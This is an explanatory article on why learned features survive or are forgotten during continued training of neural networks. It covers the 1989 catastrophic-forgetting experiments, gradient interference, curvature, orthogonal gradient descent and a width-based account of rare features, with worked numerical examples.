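# Why some learned features survive continued training: gradient interference and spare capacity in neural networks

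## What does it mean for a learned feature to survive further training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers usually train a network in several rounds, on different data and for different purposes, and each round changes the parameters that store what the network learned in earlier rounds. Some of that earlier learning survives and some is lost. Researchers have debated why since the late 1980s, first studying networks that did schoolroom addition and now language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers of language models want later training to preserve useful abilities but remove unwanted behaviour, including backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

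### Training, features and probes

Training starts from a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse on some set of examples. For a language model the loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

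$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

$\theta_k$ stands for all the parameters after $k$ steps, $J$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The loss is computed only on the current training data. The formula has no term that preserves what the network learned from other data, so whatever happens to older abilities is a side effect of reducing the current loss.

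Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the network's input, such as being written in French, that the activations represent and later computation can use. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature in the current input. If $\phi$ is the direction for "French" and $h(x)$ the activations for input $x$, the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ roughly measures the feature's strength. This view is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it among the core hypotheses of its field that still lack a rigorous proof.

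Usually nobody knows the direction in advance, so researchers train a probe to find it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a probe as a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the network's activations. The network does not change while the probe is trained. The probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen measures how well the activations encode the property. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a probe can detect a feature without showing the computation that uses it.

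### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. Supervised fine-tuning later trains it on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Reinforcement learning updates the model using feedback on its own outputs (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Many developers now add midtraining after pretraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any intermediate phase that adds specialised data, such as code or mathematics, while keeping some general text.

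The stages differ greatly in size. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists 7.1 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 100 billion for midtraining, followed by supervised fine-tuning, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The order of the stages also varies. Developers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the largest model in the *K2-Horizon* family (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens and midtrained it on about 1.9 trillion. They then trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and ran a last round of supervised fine-tuning. Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, and "continued training" covers any of the later stages.

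### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published an experiment that gave the problem its name. They taught a small network the sums that involve the number one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then taught it the sums that involve two. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth trial, the network answered none of the ones correctly. People also forget old associations when they learn new material, but gradually. French attributed the network's forgetting to its single set of shared parameters, which also allows such networks to generalise.

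Hetherington and Seidenberg replied to McCloskey and Cohen the same year in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). They rebuilt the network and found the same collapse on the ones, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to an average of 2.8 after five passes through the twos. They then trained the network on the ones again, which McCloskey and Cohen had not done. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. To check that this was more than the ordinary speed of learning, they also retrained the network on a mixture of the old ones and new sums with three. Errors on the two sets differed little over the first five passes, but over the first 25 the network made fewer errors on the ones, so its parameters had kept something from the original training even when its answers were wrong.

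### Three tests of survival

"Forgotten" can therefore mean several things, as a bilingual model shows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model of about 34 million parameters on documents that switch randomly between English and French from one sentence to the next, then continued training it on English alone. Whether the model's French survived depends on which meaning of "forgotten" is used.

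The output test checks whether the behaviour still appears. Luo and colleagues let the model write freely and counted how many of its sentences were in French. This test is the easiest to run but also the easiest to misread, because a model can stop producing French while retaining everything it needs to produce it. This is called *suppression*. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes the same error in machine unlearning, where developers deliberately try to delete something from a network. In its experiments on image classifiers, low accuracy on the deleted classes did not show that the network's internals resembled those of a network retrained without those classes.

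The readout test checks whether a probe can still find the feature in the activations. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) fit one probe before the new training and a fresh one after it, and measured forgetting in the representation by the drop in accuracy. The second probe has to be fresh because an old one can fail when a feature has only moved. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that probes fitted to an image classifier's old activations did badly on its later ones, but that a simple linear translation between the two sets of activations restored most of the accuracy. The features had mostly moved, though a remaining gap suggested that some had also degraded.

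Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduces an image experiment in which probe accuracy on one task fell quickly, as training moved on, to its level before the network had trained on that task. The remaining accuracy could have come from general-purpose features. Similarly, a probe on the bilingual model could separate French from English by spelling alone. Luo and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, between the activations for a real French sentence and those for the same sentence with its words shuffled. If the two sets of activations are similar, the model no longer encodes what makes the sentence coherent.

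Hetherington and Seidenberg's relearning test briefly retrains a network on the lost material and measures how fast the ability returns. This test also needs a baseline, since English and French have much in common. Luo and colleagues included a model trained only on English, and it learned French faster than an untrained network did. So a quick recovery counts as evidence of surviving French only if it is faster than the English-only model's learning.

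The tests can give different results on the same network at the same moment. In the bilingual model, French vanished from the output well before the internal representations of French decayed. Conversely, an old probe can fail because the features have moved, while relearning is quick because little has been lost. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) responds to doubts about probes by combining probes with evidence from saved checkpoints and the performance recovered after resetting the classifier. This seems the right approach, since a claim that a feature "survived" means little unless the reader knows which test it passed.

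### Measuring how much a network forgot

Most of the literature reports the output test, as a change in accuracy. Let $a_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after the network has finished training on task $t$, with $T$ tasks in all. Average forgetting is the peak accuracy on each earlier task minus its final accuracy, averaged over those tasks:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{t} a_{t,i} - a_{T,i}\right)$$

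Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) use this measure in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) prefer relative forgetting, which divides each task's drop by that task's peak before averaging. They justify the change with two hypothetical models. In the bilingual example, the first model's score on a French test would fall from 100% to 80% after the English-only training, and the second's from 40% to 30%.

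| | Before | After | Average forgetting | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 20% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 25% |

Model 2 retained its French better as measured by average forgetting, but Model 1 did better on relative forgetting. Both figures are correct, but the choice of measure matters when the models differ in size, because larger networks tend to reach higher peak scores and so have more points to lose. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments on a sequence of image tasks, accuracy on each task just after learning it rose from 81.1% to 87.5% as the network became eight times wider.

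For language models, researchers often measure a rise in loss instead. Liu and colleagues, for example, measure how much fine-tuning raises the loss on held-out pretraining text. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness that all of these measures share. New training can also improve performance on old tasks, and a score that combines these gains with the declines will hide some of the forgetting. A network can also lose knowledge with no immediate change in its score.

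### The hypothesis about size

Two explanations of survival appeal to the size of the network, and they are easy to run together.

Gradient interference is the effect that an update made for one set of data has on the loss for another, and it does harm when the two gradients point in opposing directions. The interference explanation is that updates for new data do less harm in a larger network, either because the gradients for old and new data are closer to right angles or because the new gradients are weaker. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues for weaker gradients. A task changes the parameters only through its residual signal, the part of the task that the network's features do not yet explain. A wide enough network explains the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients shrink and stop overwriting the features of rare ones. Applied to the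 bilingual model, this would mean that a large network already predicts English so well that more English barely changes its parameters, and it keeps its French. This goes beyond what the paper showed, because it studied tasks within one training mixture, where the rare ones still appear occasionally, whereas English-only training includes no French.

According to the capacity explanation, a feature in a larger network may survive even a strong update because the network has spare capacity or redundancy. Spare capacity is room to store new information without overwriting the old, so the new information could go into unused parameters. Redundancy means that several parts of the network carry the same feature, so the others could still work if one is damaged.

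The explanations make different predictions. If features survive because updates interfere with them less, a single update on English should raise the loss on French by less in the larger model. If they survive because the model has spare capacity, forgetting should depend on the amount of new material relative to that capacity, and should begin once the capacity runs out. If they survive because they are stored redundantly, it should be possible to delete some of the units that carry a feature and still find it.

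Huang and colleagues' account connects gradient interference with spare capacity, since greater width both weakens the common tasks' gradients and leaves units free for rare tasks. But capacity alone cannot explain forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues constructed a pair of tasks on which a one-layer linear model forgets nothing, while a two-layer linear model can forget. Both models can represent the same functions, so the difference must come from how gradient descent updates them.

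The main rival explanation is that a feature survives because later training has no systematic effect on it, regardless of the network's size or spare capacity. English text contains no French sentences, so perhaps the English loss favours neither keeping the French features nor destroying them. Luo and colleagues propose this for models trained on an artificial grammar and then restricted to part of it. They argue that once the output has adapted, the average gradient neither damages nor protects the unused representations, and only *drift*, the accumulated random variation between updates, slowly degrades them. If so, survival should depend on how long and how noisy the later training is, and a small network might keep its French features about as well as a large one.

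Interference is weak under both the interference explanation and its rival, so measuring weak interference in a single network cannot decide between them. They differ on whether it is weak because of the network's size or because of the new data's content. One test would be to give a small and a large bilingual model the same English-only training and see which keeps its French longer. The result would still be hard to interpret, because width can also change how far a network's internal features move during training. Graldi and colleagues found that extra width reduced forgetting only when it made those features move less.

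## When does a training step on new data damage an old feature?

Gradient descent on new data uses only the gradient of the new loss, so whether a step does harm depends on the slope of the old loss in the direction of that step.

### The inner-product rule

Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on old data (French text, for the bilingual model) and $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradient of the loss on new data (English text). One step of gradient descent on the new data changes the parameters by $-\eta g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, the old loss changes by its slope times the distance moved. With many parameters, that product becomes an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results:

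$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The inner product of the two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and the step lowers both the old loss and the new one. If they are at right angles, the old loss stays the same to a first approximation. If they point in opposing directions, the inner product is negative and the old loss rises. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. They also point out that both require the examples to share parameters.

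Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the gradients have lengths 2 and 3, and the cosine between them is −0.5. The old loss then rises by 0.03. A cosine of −0.05 would cut the rise to 0.003, and so would a gradient one tenth as long on the new data. The interference explanation assumes that larger networks have cosines closer to zero or shorter gradients on new data.

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (Ibrahim, 2026) tested the rule in a very simple simulated electrical circuit whose conductances are the trainable parameters. The circuit first learned to output 1 for one input and 0 for another. It then learned a second task on the same two inputs, with targets that ranged from identical to fully reversed. The circuit forgot nothing when the targets were identical and the gradients were aligned, and it forgot the most when the targets were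 fully reversed and the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

Across a wider set of random second tasks, however, the gradient overlap at the start of the new training correlated only moderately with eventual forgetting (−0.691). The squared difference between the old and new targets correlated much more strongly (0.945). The overlap describes a single step from one setting of the weights, and both gradients change as training goes on.

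The rule also assumes that the optimiser follows the current gradient, which most optimisers do not quite do. With momentum, each update includes a fading sum of earlier gradients. If $\delta$ is the optimiser's actual displacement, the first-order change in the old loss is $g_{\text{old}} \cdot \delta$, which can be an increase even when following the current new gradient alone would do no harm. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, found this in language models of 135 to 600 million parameters trained to classify texts by sentiment and then by topic. In all 13 runs that they analysed step by step, the current gradients tended on balance to protect the probability that the models gave to the old set of answers, while the earlier gradients stored in the momentum lowered it. In one run the associated loss rose by 10.5. Momentum contributed +11.2, the current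 gradients contributed −2.7, and the rest came from effects that the first-order rule misses. Most of the harm came from gradients of the new task that were at least five steps old.

*Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) reports that, on an image benchmark, more momentum always meant more forgetting of the first task if the stored gradients carried over between tasks. The relationship was less consistent when the experimenters cleared those gradients before each new task.

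### The tangent kernel between old and new examples

The inner product mixes together two things: how much the old and new examples rely on the same parameters, and how much the model still has to learn from the new ones. It is possible to separate them. Take a model with a single output $f(x)$ and a squared loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$, where $y$ is the target. The gradient of this loss is the error, $r = f(x) - y$, times the gradient of the output. A step on a new example therefore changes the output on an old example by

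$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta\, K(x_{\text{old}}, x_{\text{new}})\, r_{\text{new}}, \qquad K(x_{\text{old}}, x_{\text{new}}) = \nabla f(x_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla f(x_{\text{new}})$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, here taken across two tasks. It is large when parameter changes that move the new output also move the old one. Multiplying the whole expression by the old error, $r_{\text{old}}$, gives the inner-product rule again.

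If either $K$ or $r_{\text{new}}$ is zero, the old output does not move. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) derives the same two conditions for sequences of tasks. A model that already predicts the new task perfectly forgets nothing when trained on it, however much the tasks overlap. The new error, $r_{\text{new}}$, is the simplest form of the residual signal that shrinks with width in Huang and colleagues' account.

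Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended this kind of analysis to language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents their formula for how a training step on one prompt changes the log-probabilities for another. The change is a product of three factors, plus an error term that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The first factor is the gap between the model's predictions and the target on the training prompt, the second is the tangent kernel between the two prompts, and the third converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The formula applies directly only to the first token of a response, because each later token also depends on the tokens before it.

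The kernel is most useful when it stays constant during training, because one measurement at the start then predicts the whole course of forgetting. This happens in the lazy regime, where the network behaves almost like a linear model. In the rich regime, the kernel changes as the features change, so Graldi and colleagues treat the theory of Doan and colleagues as limited to lazy networks. Fine-tuned language models seem to fall between these regimes. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel of such models changed during fine-tuning but its directional structure stayed very stable.

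### A worked example with two inputs

In a linear model the kernel is exactly constant, so we can calculate the damage by hand. Let the model be $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds the parameters. The old data consist of one input $a$ of length 1 with a target of 1. Setting $w = a$ fits this example perfectly, since $a \cdot a = 1$.

The new data consist of one input $b$, also of length 1, whose overlap with $a$ is $a \cdot b = c$. Before any new training the model outputs $c$ for $b$. If the target for $b$ is $y$, the error is $c - y$. Every gradient step on $b$ moves $w$ along the direction of $b$, and training stops when the output for $b$ reaches $y$, which happens at

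$$w = a + (y - c)\,b$$

The output for the old input is then $a \cdot w = 1 + c(y - c)$, which equals $1 + c(1-c)$ if the new target is 1 and $1 - c(1+c)$ if it is −1.

| Overlap $c$ | Old output, new target 1 | Old loss, new target 1 | Old output, new target −1 | Old loss, new target −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.004 | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.281 |
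| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Training on $b$ damages the old output for $a$ only when there is both overlap and conflict, meaning that the new target differs from what the model already predicts for $b$. With no overlap, the model can learn even the opposite target without affecting the old output. With complete overlap and the same target, the model already gives the right answer for $b$, so nothing changes. Conflict can occur even when both inputs have the same target. For example, at $c = 0.5$ with a target of 1 for both, the model at first predicts 0.5 for $b$, and correcting this raises the output for $a$ to 1.25.

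When the targets agree, the shift $c(1-c)$ is largest at $c = 0.5$, so partly similar inputs interfere more than identical or unrelated ones. Researchers have also found that forgetting in larger networks is often worst when two tasks are moderately similar. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* explains this pattern in terms of features. Very different tasks use separate features, and very similar tasks use the same features in the same way, but moderately similar tasks share features that they need to use differently.

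Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give the general form of this calculation for any number of inputs:

$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} = -K_{\text{old,new}}\, K_{\text{new,new}}^{-1}\, r_{\text{new}}$$

$K_{\text{old,new}}$ is now a table of kernel values between every old and every new example, and $K_{\text{new,new}}$ is the same table among the new examples. The inverse of $K_{\text{new,new}}$ accounts for overlap among the new examples. With one old and one new input of length 1, the formula reduces to the shift $c(y-c)$ above. We can compute all of it before taking the first step on the new task.

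The formula is exact when developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer. In that setting, Hidekel and Raviv's predicted shifts matched the direction of the real ones almost perfectly on two large image models. The damage was also concentrated, with one to six directions in the space of old outputs accounting for 50% to 90% of the shift on two standard image benchmarks. When training changes the inner layers too, the formula is only an approximation that holds near the starting point.

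### Damage from curvature

The inner-product rule gives the wrong prediction for the worked example. Before training on $b$, the error on $a$ is zero, so the old gradient is zero and the rule predicts no change in the old loss. But with opposite targets and an overlap of 0.5, the old loss rose to 0.281.

The rule fails because it uses only the slope of the old loss, and at the bottom of a valley the slope is zero in every direction. What matters there is how steeply the sides rise. A more accurate approximation for a total displacement $\Delta$ includes a second term:

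$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx g_{\text{old}} \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which gives the curvature in each direction. In the worked example, the curvature term is $\tfrac{1}{2}c^2(y-c)^2$, exactly the old loss in the table.

Curvature can vary greatly between directions. A displacement of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the old loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. The same displacement along a direction with curvature 0.01 raises it by only 0.00005. The network's weights can therefore change a lot during new training while barely raising the old loss, provided they move along the flat directions.

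Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this term to put an upper limit on forgetting of half the largest curvature times the squared length of the displacement. They then trained networks on two successive image tasks, with and without settings that favour flat minima. The forgetting score was 1.6 with the flat settings on both tasks, 4.8 with them on the first task only, 12.5 with them on the second only, and 19.4 with them on neither. So the flatness of the minimum found on the old task had more effect than the way the network learned the new task. The limit is loose in large networks, as the researchers acknowledge, because a displacement is unlikely to lie along the one direction of largest curvature among millions.

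*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same reasoning to fine-tuned language models. Training on SaferDialogues, a safety dataset, left the model in a flatter region of the loss landscape than training on other safety data did, and the model later forgot less of what it had learned from SaferDialogues.

The slope term vanishes only if the network has finished learning the old task. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in small image classifiers during the first 20 steps of new training. Where the old task was well learned, its gradient was only 2% to 7% as long as the new task's, and curvature accounted for most of the damage. In a small network that had reached only 78% accuracy, the old task's gradient was 94% as long as the new task's in the setting where forgetting was slow, and slope caused 57% of the damage. The slope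 term therefore matters for language models, which rarely reach zero loss on anything as varied as pretraining text.

Among 19 large single-step rises in the old loss in two of their model families, Ruscio and colleagues found that the first-order term accounted for most of the rise in 17. This is compatible with the curvature argument, because they measured the slope afresh at each step of the new training, whereas the curvature argument concerns the whole displacement from the old minimum. In the worked example, the first step on $b$ starts where the old gradient is zero, but it moves the model up the side of the valley, and from the second step onwards the old and new gradients oppose each other. In general, if the old gradient starts at zero, it is about $-\eta H g_{\text{new}}$ after one step, so curvature creates the slope that later steps climb. Kwapong found that the size of $H g_{\text{new}}$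 early in training predicted which runs would forget most when the old task was well learned, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, but hardly at all in the half-trained network.

The angle between gradients is therefore a poor measure of damage by itself. In the worked example with $c = 0.5$, the cosine from the second step onwards is −0.5 whether the new target is 1 or −1, but a target of −1 causes nine times as much damage because the error is three times as large. Exactly at the old minimum, the angle is undefined because the old gradient is zero.

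None of these formulas contains the size of the network. Size can therefore reduce forgetting from interference only by reducing the kernel overlaps, the errors on the new data or the curvature along the network's path. Researchers have looked for such differences by measuring gradient angles in networks of different widths and by measuring gradients inside language models.

### Dormant features

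In one case, the gradient leaves stored information unchanged regardless of the layer's size. Many networks use units that output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a unit computes $h = \max(0, u \cdot x)$ and passes $v h$ on to the output, where $u$ holds its incoming weights and $v$ is its outgoing weight. If $u \cdot x$ is negative for every new input, the unit is dormant: $h$ is always zero, and a small change in $u$ or $v$ has no effect on the new loss, so the gradient for both is exactly zero. In the bilingual model, a unit that responds only to French would be dormant as long as the training text was entirely English.

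A dormant unit's weights can change even while they receive no gradient from the new loss. Many optimisers apply weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 37% of its original size in 100,000 steps. If the incoming and outgoing weights both shrink this much, the unit's contribution to the output falls to about 14%. Momentum can also change these weights, but its effect is shorter-lived. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) reports updates to inactive units under the Adam optimiser and, to a lesser degree, under gradient descent with momentum, but none under plain gradient descent. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, the stored gradient fades to under 1% within 44 steps, so momentum mostly affects units that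 keep switching on and off.

The other danger is that the rest of the network changes around the unit. Earlier layers may send it different inputs, and later layers may use its output differently. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) isolates this effect mathematically in a model that keeps separate blocks of weights for separate categories of data. Training on new data leaves the blocks it does not use unchanged. The model still forgets the other categories, but only because training also changes a set of weights that all categories share. Holding those shared weights fixed eliminates this forgetting.

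In the toy model from *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a one-layer version kept its old features intact when successive tasks used completely separate features, as the mathematics predicts. Versions with more layers still forgot a little, apparently because the old features grew stronger and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly. Forgetting was far worse when old features stayed active during the new task but were useless for it. Nothing in the new loss favored preserving these features, but its gradients could still change them because they were active.

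True dormancy is probably rare in language models. A single unit usually responds to several unrelated features, so a unit that helps represent French may also be active on English text. The weights that carry the French feature then receive gradients during training on English, even if the new data contains no French.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

If harm comes from moving along directions that the old outputs depend on, an optimiser can simply refuse to move along them. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, built a method on this idea. After the old task, they store the gradient of the network's output for a sample of old examples and convert these gradients into a set of directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ at right angles to each other. During new training they subtract from each gradient the part that lies along any stored direction:

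$$\tilde{g} = g_{\text{new}} - \sum_i \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot v_i}{v_i \cdot v_i}\, v_i$$

In the worked example, removing the stored direction $a$ from $b$ leaves $b - ca$, and moving any distance along $b - ca$ keeps the old output at exactly 1. With $c = 0.5$, the model can still reach the new target of −1, but it has to move about 1.73 instead of 1.5. With $c = 1$, $b - ca$ is zero, so the model keeps the old output and cannot learn the new target.

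The method stores gradients of the output rather than the loss because the loss gradient is close to zero on well-learned examples and carries almost no information about what to protect. The same problem made the inner-product rule fail. Doan and colleagues note this weakness in Gradient Episodic Memory, an earlier method that uses loss gradients and therefore gives the least protection to the tasks that the network has learned best.

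Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Accuracy on the first version ended at 79.5% with their method, orthogonal gradient descent, and 60.6% with ordinary gradient descent, while a network trained on all the versions together reached 93.2%. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama later proved that the method prevents forgetting in the lazy regime (*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, 2020), but found that changes in the kernel matter in practice. The stored directions describe the network at the end of the old task, so they become less accurate as its weights change, especially with large learning rates.

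Memory is another obstacle. Each stored direction has one number per parameter, so storing a thousand directions takes a thousand times as much memory as the model. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) works with each layer's inputs instead. A weight change $\Delta W$ leaves a layer's response to the old data the same if $\Delta W x = 0$ for every old input $x$ to that layer. Hidekel and Raviv report that methods of this kind, including orthogonal gradient descent, still fail when all tasks share one output layer that must choose among the classes of every task. They argue that the directions that need protection are patterns across the network's outputs, and that limiting how individual parameters move does not isolate those patterns.

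## How could a larger model keep rare features from being overwritten?

Huang and colleagues argue that a wider network has less left to learn from common data, so updates on that data stop undoing what the network learns from rare examples. They derived this account in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly, tested it in simulations, and looked for the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

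### Which features the best encoder keeps

The mathematical model is a mixture of regression tasks, in which a network predicts numbers from other numbers. Each example belongs to one task, and the network receives that task's label. A shared encoder compresses the input (1,024 random numbers in the simulations) into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the width. A separate linear decoder for each task then computes the answer from those $N$ numbers.

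A feature here is a direction in the input that a task depends on. Its strength, $s$, is the amount by which the task's loss falls when the encoder captures that direction. If the task makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the examples, capturing the feature lowers the average loss by

$$u = \pi s$$

A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by the share of examples that belong to its task. A feature of strength 1 in a task that makes up 3% of the examples has a utility of 0.03. A feature of strength 0.05 in a task that makes up 40% has a utility of only 0.02, although its task is more common.

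When the features are at right angles to each other, the encoder with the lowest average loss captures the $N$ features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to. Pointing one of its $N$ directions between two features would capture only a weighted average of their utilities, which is never more than the higher of the two. The remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of the features the encoder leaves out.

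Simulations closely matched this ranking. For 32 tasks with one feature each, the theory predicts that the encoder needs a width of $k$ to learn the $k$th most common task, and the trained encoders matched this as closely as the choice of widths allowed. In related runs, Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 to 1 million steps, and the tasks that did not fit stayed unlearned. When tasks differed in how many features they needed, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

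### The critical width

Suppose the common tasks have five features, with utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.02, and a rare task has one feature with a utility of 0.03.

| Width | Common features captured | Rare feature captured? | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.04 | No | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.04 | Yes | 0.02 |
| 6 | All five | Yes | 0 |

At width 4, the model would have to give up the common feature worth 0.04 to capture the rare one, and the remaining loss would rise to 0.06. At width 5, the rare feature displaces the weakest common feature, which is worth only 0.02.

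Huang and colleagues prove the general rule by starting from the best encoder for the common tasks alone and rotating one of its directions towards the rare feature by an angle $\alpha$. If $\mu$ is the utility of the common feature that this direction captured, and $u_r$ is the utility of the rare one, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta L = (\mu - u_r)\sin^2\alpha$$

The change is negative only if the rare feature has the higher utility. The critical width is therefore the smallest width at which the rare feature has a higher utility than the weakest common feature in the encoder, which is 5 in the example.

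Below the critical width, training leaves out the rare feature because the average loss is lower when the encoder captures something else. The network could represent the feature, since even an encoder of width 1 could capture it if the rare task were the only one.

### The bound on gradients from common tasks

So far this is an account of the best solution, and it does not explain how gradient descent reaches it. The link is the residual signal of the common tasks, $\delta$, which in this model is the total utility of the common features that the encoder has not captured. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the common tasks with respect to the encoder cannot be longer than

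$$2\sqrt{\lambda_1 \delta}$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the utility of the strongest common feature, 0.5 in the example. The bound for an encoder trained on the common tasks alone falls as it gets wider:

| Width | Residual signal $\delta$ | Bound on the common gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

At width 5, the encoder can capture all the common features, so both the residual and the bound are zero. Because of the square root, the bound falls more slowly than the residual. Between widths 2 and 4, the residual falls to an eighth, but the bound falls only to about a third.

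The true gradient can be much smaller than the bound. At the best encoder for the common tasks, their gradient is zero at every width, because no small rotation can reduce their loss. The common tasks produce a gradient only after something else, such as an update on a rare example, has moved the encoder. If the update has rotated the weakest direction by $\alpha$ towards the rare feature, differentiating the formula for $\Delta L$ gives a common gradient of $\mu \sin 2\alpha$, which reverses the rotation, and a rare gradient of $u_r \sin 2\alpha$, which extends it. At width 4, $\mu$ is 0.04 and $u_r$ is 0.03, so on average the encoder rotates back. At width 5, $\mu$ is 0.02 and $u_r$ is still 0.03, so on average it rotates further towards the rare feature. At width 6, the common tasks don't use the sixth direction, so they produce no gradient on it.

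The rare feature's survival therefore depends on the utility of the common feature competing for the same direction, not on a low bound. Once the width-5 encoder has captured the rare feature, the common tasks are missing a feature worth 0.02, as they are at width 4, and the bound is 0.20 in both cases. Yet the rare feature survives at only one of the two widths, because the utility of the competing feature differs. In this model, weaker interference and extra room describe the same allocation, so evidence for one is usually evidence for the other.

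In the simulations, the encoder captured almost nothing of the rarest task until the residual of the common tasks fell below the threshold the theory predicted, and then it captured much more. This held for four distributions of task frequency. The more the common tasks dominated the mixture, the lower this threshold was.

The simulations used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient one-tenth as large does not necessarily produce an update one-tenth as large. Weak gradients therefore lead less directly to weak overwriting in practice than in the mathematics, which assumes plain gradient descent.

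### The update-and-forget cycle

Average utilities leave out the timing of the rare examples. Huang and colleagues illustrate its effect with an encoder of width 1 and two tasks of equal strength, one common and one rare. Suppose a rare example has rotated the encoder by a small angle $\alpha_0$ towards the rare feature, and $G$ common examples follow. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each common step multiplies the angle by about $1 - 2\eta$, so

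$$\alpha_G \approx (1-2\eta)^G \alpha_0 \approx e^{-2\eta G}\alpha_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the encoder keeps about 82% of the rotation after 10 common steps, 13% after 100, and almost none after 500, so if the next rare example arrives then, the encoder has to start again. In a similar simulation with two units instead of one, each task ended up with its own unit.

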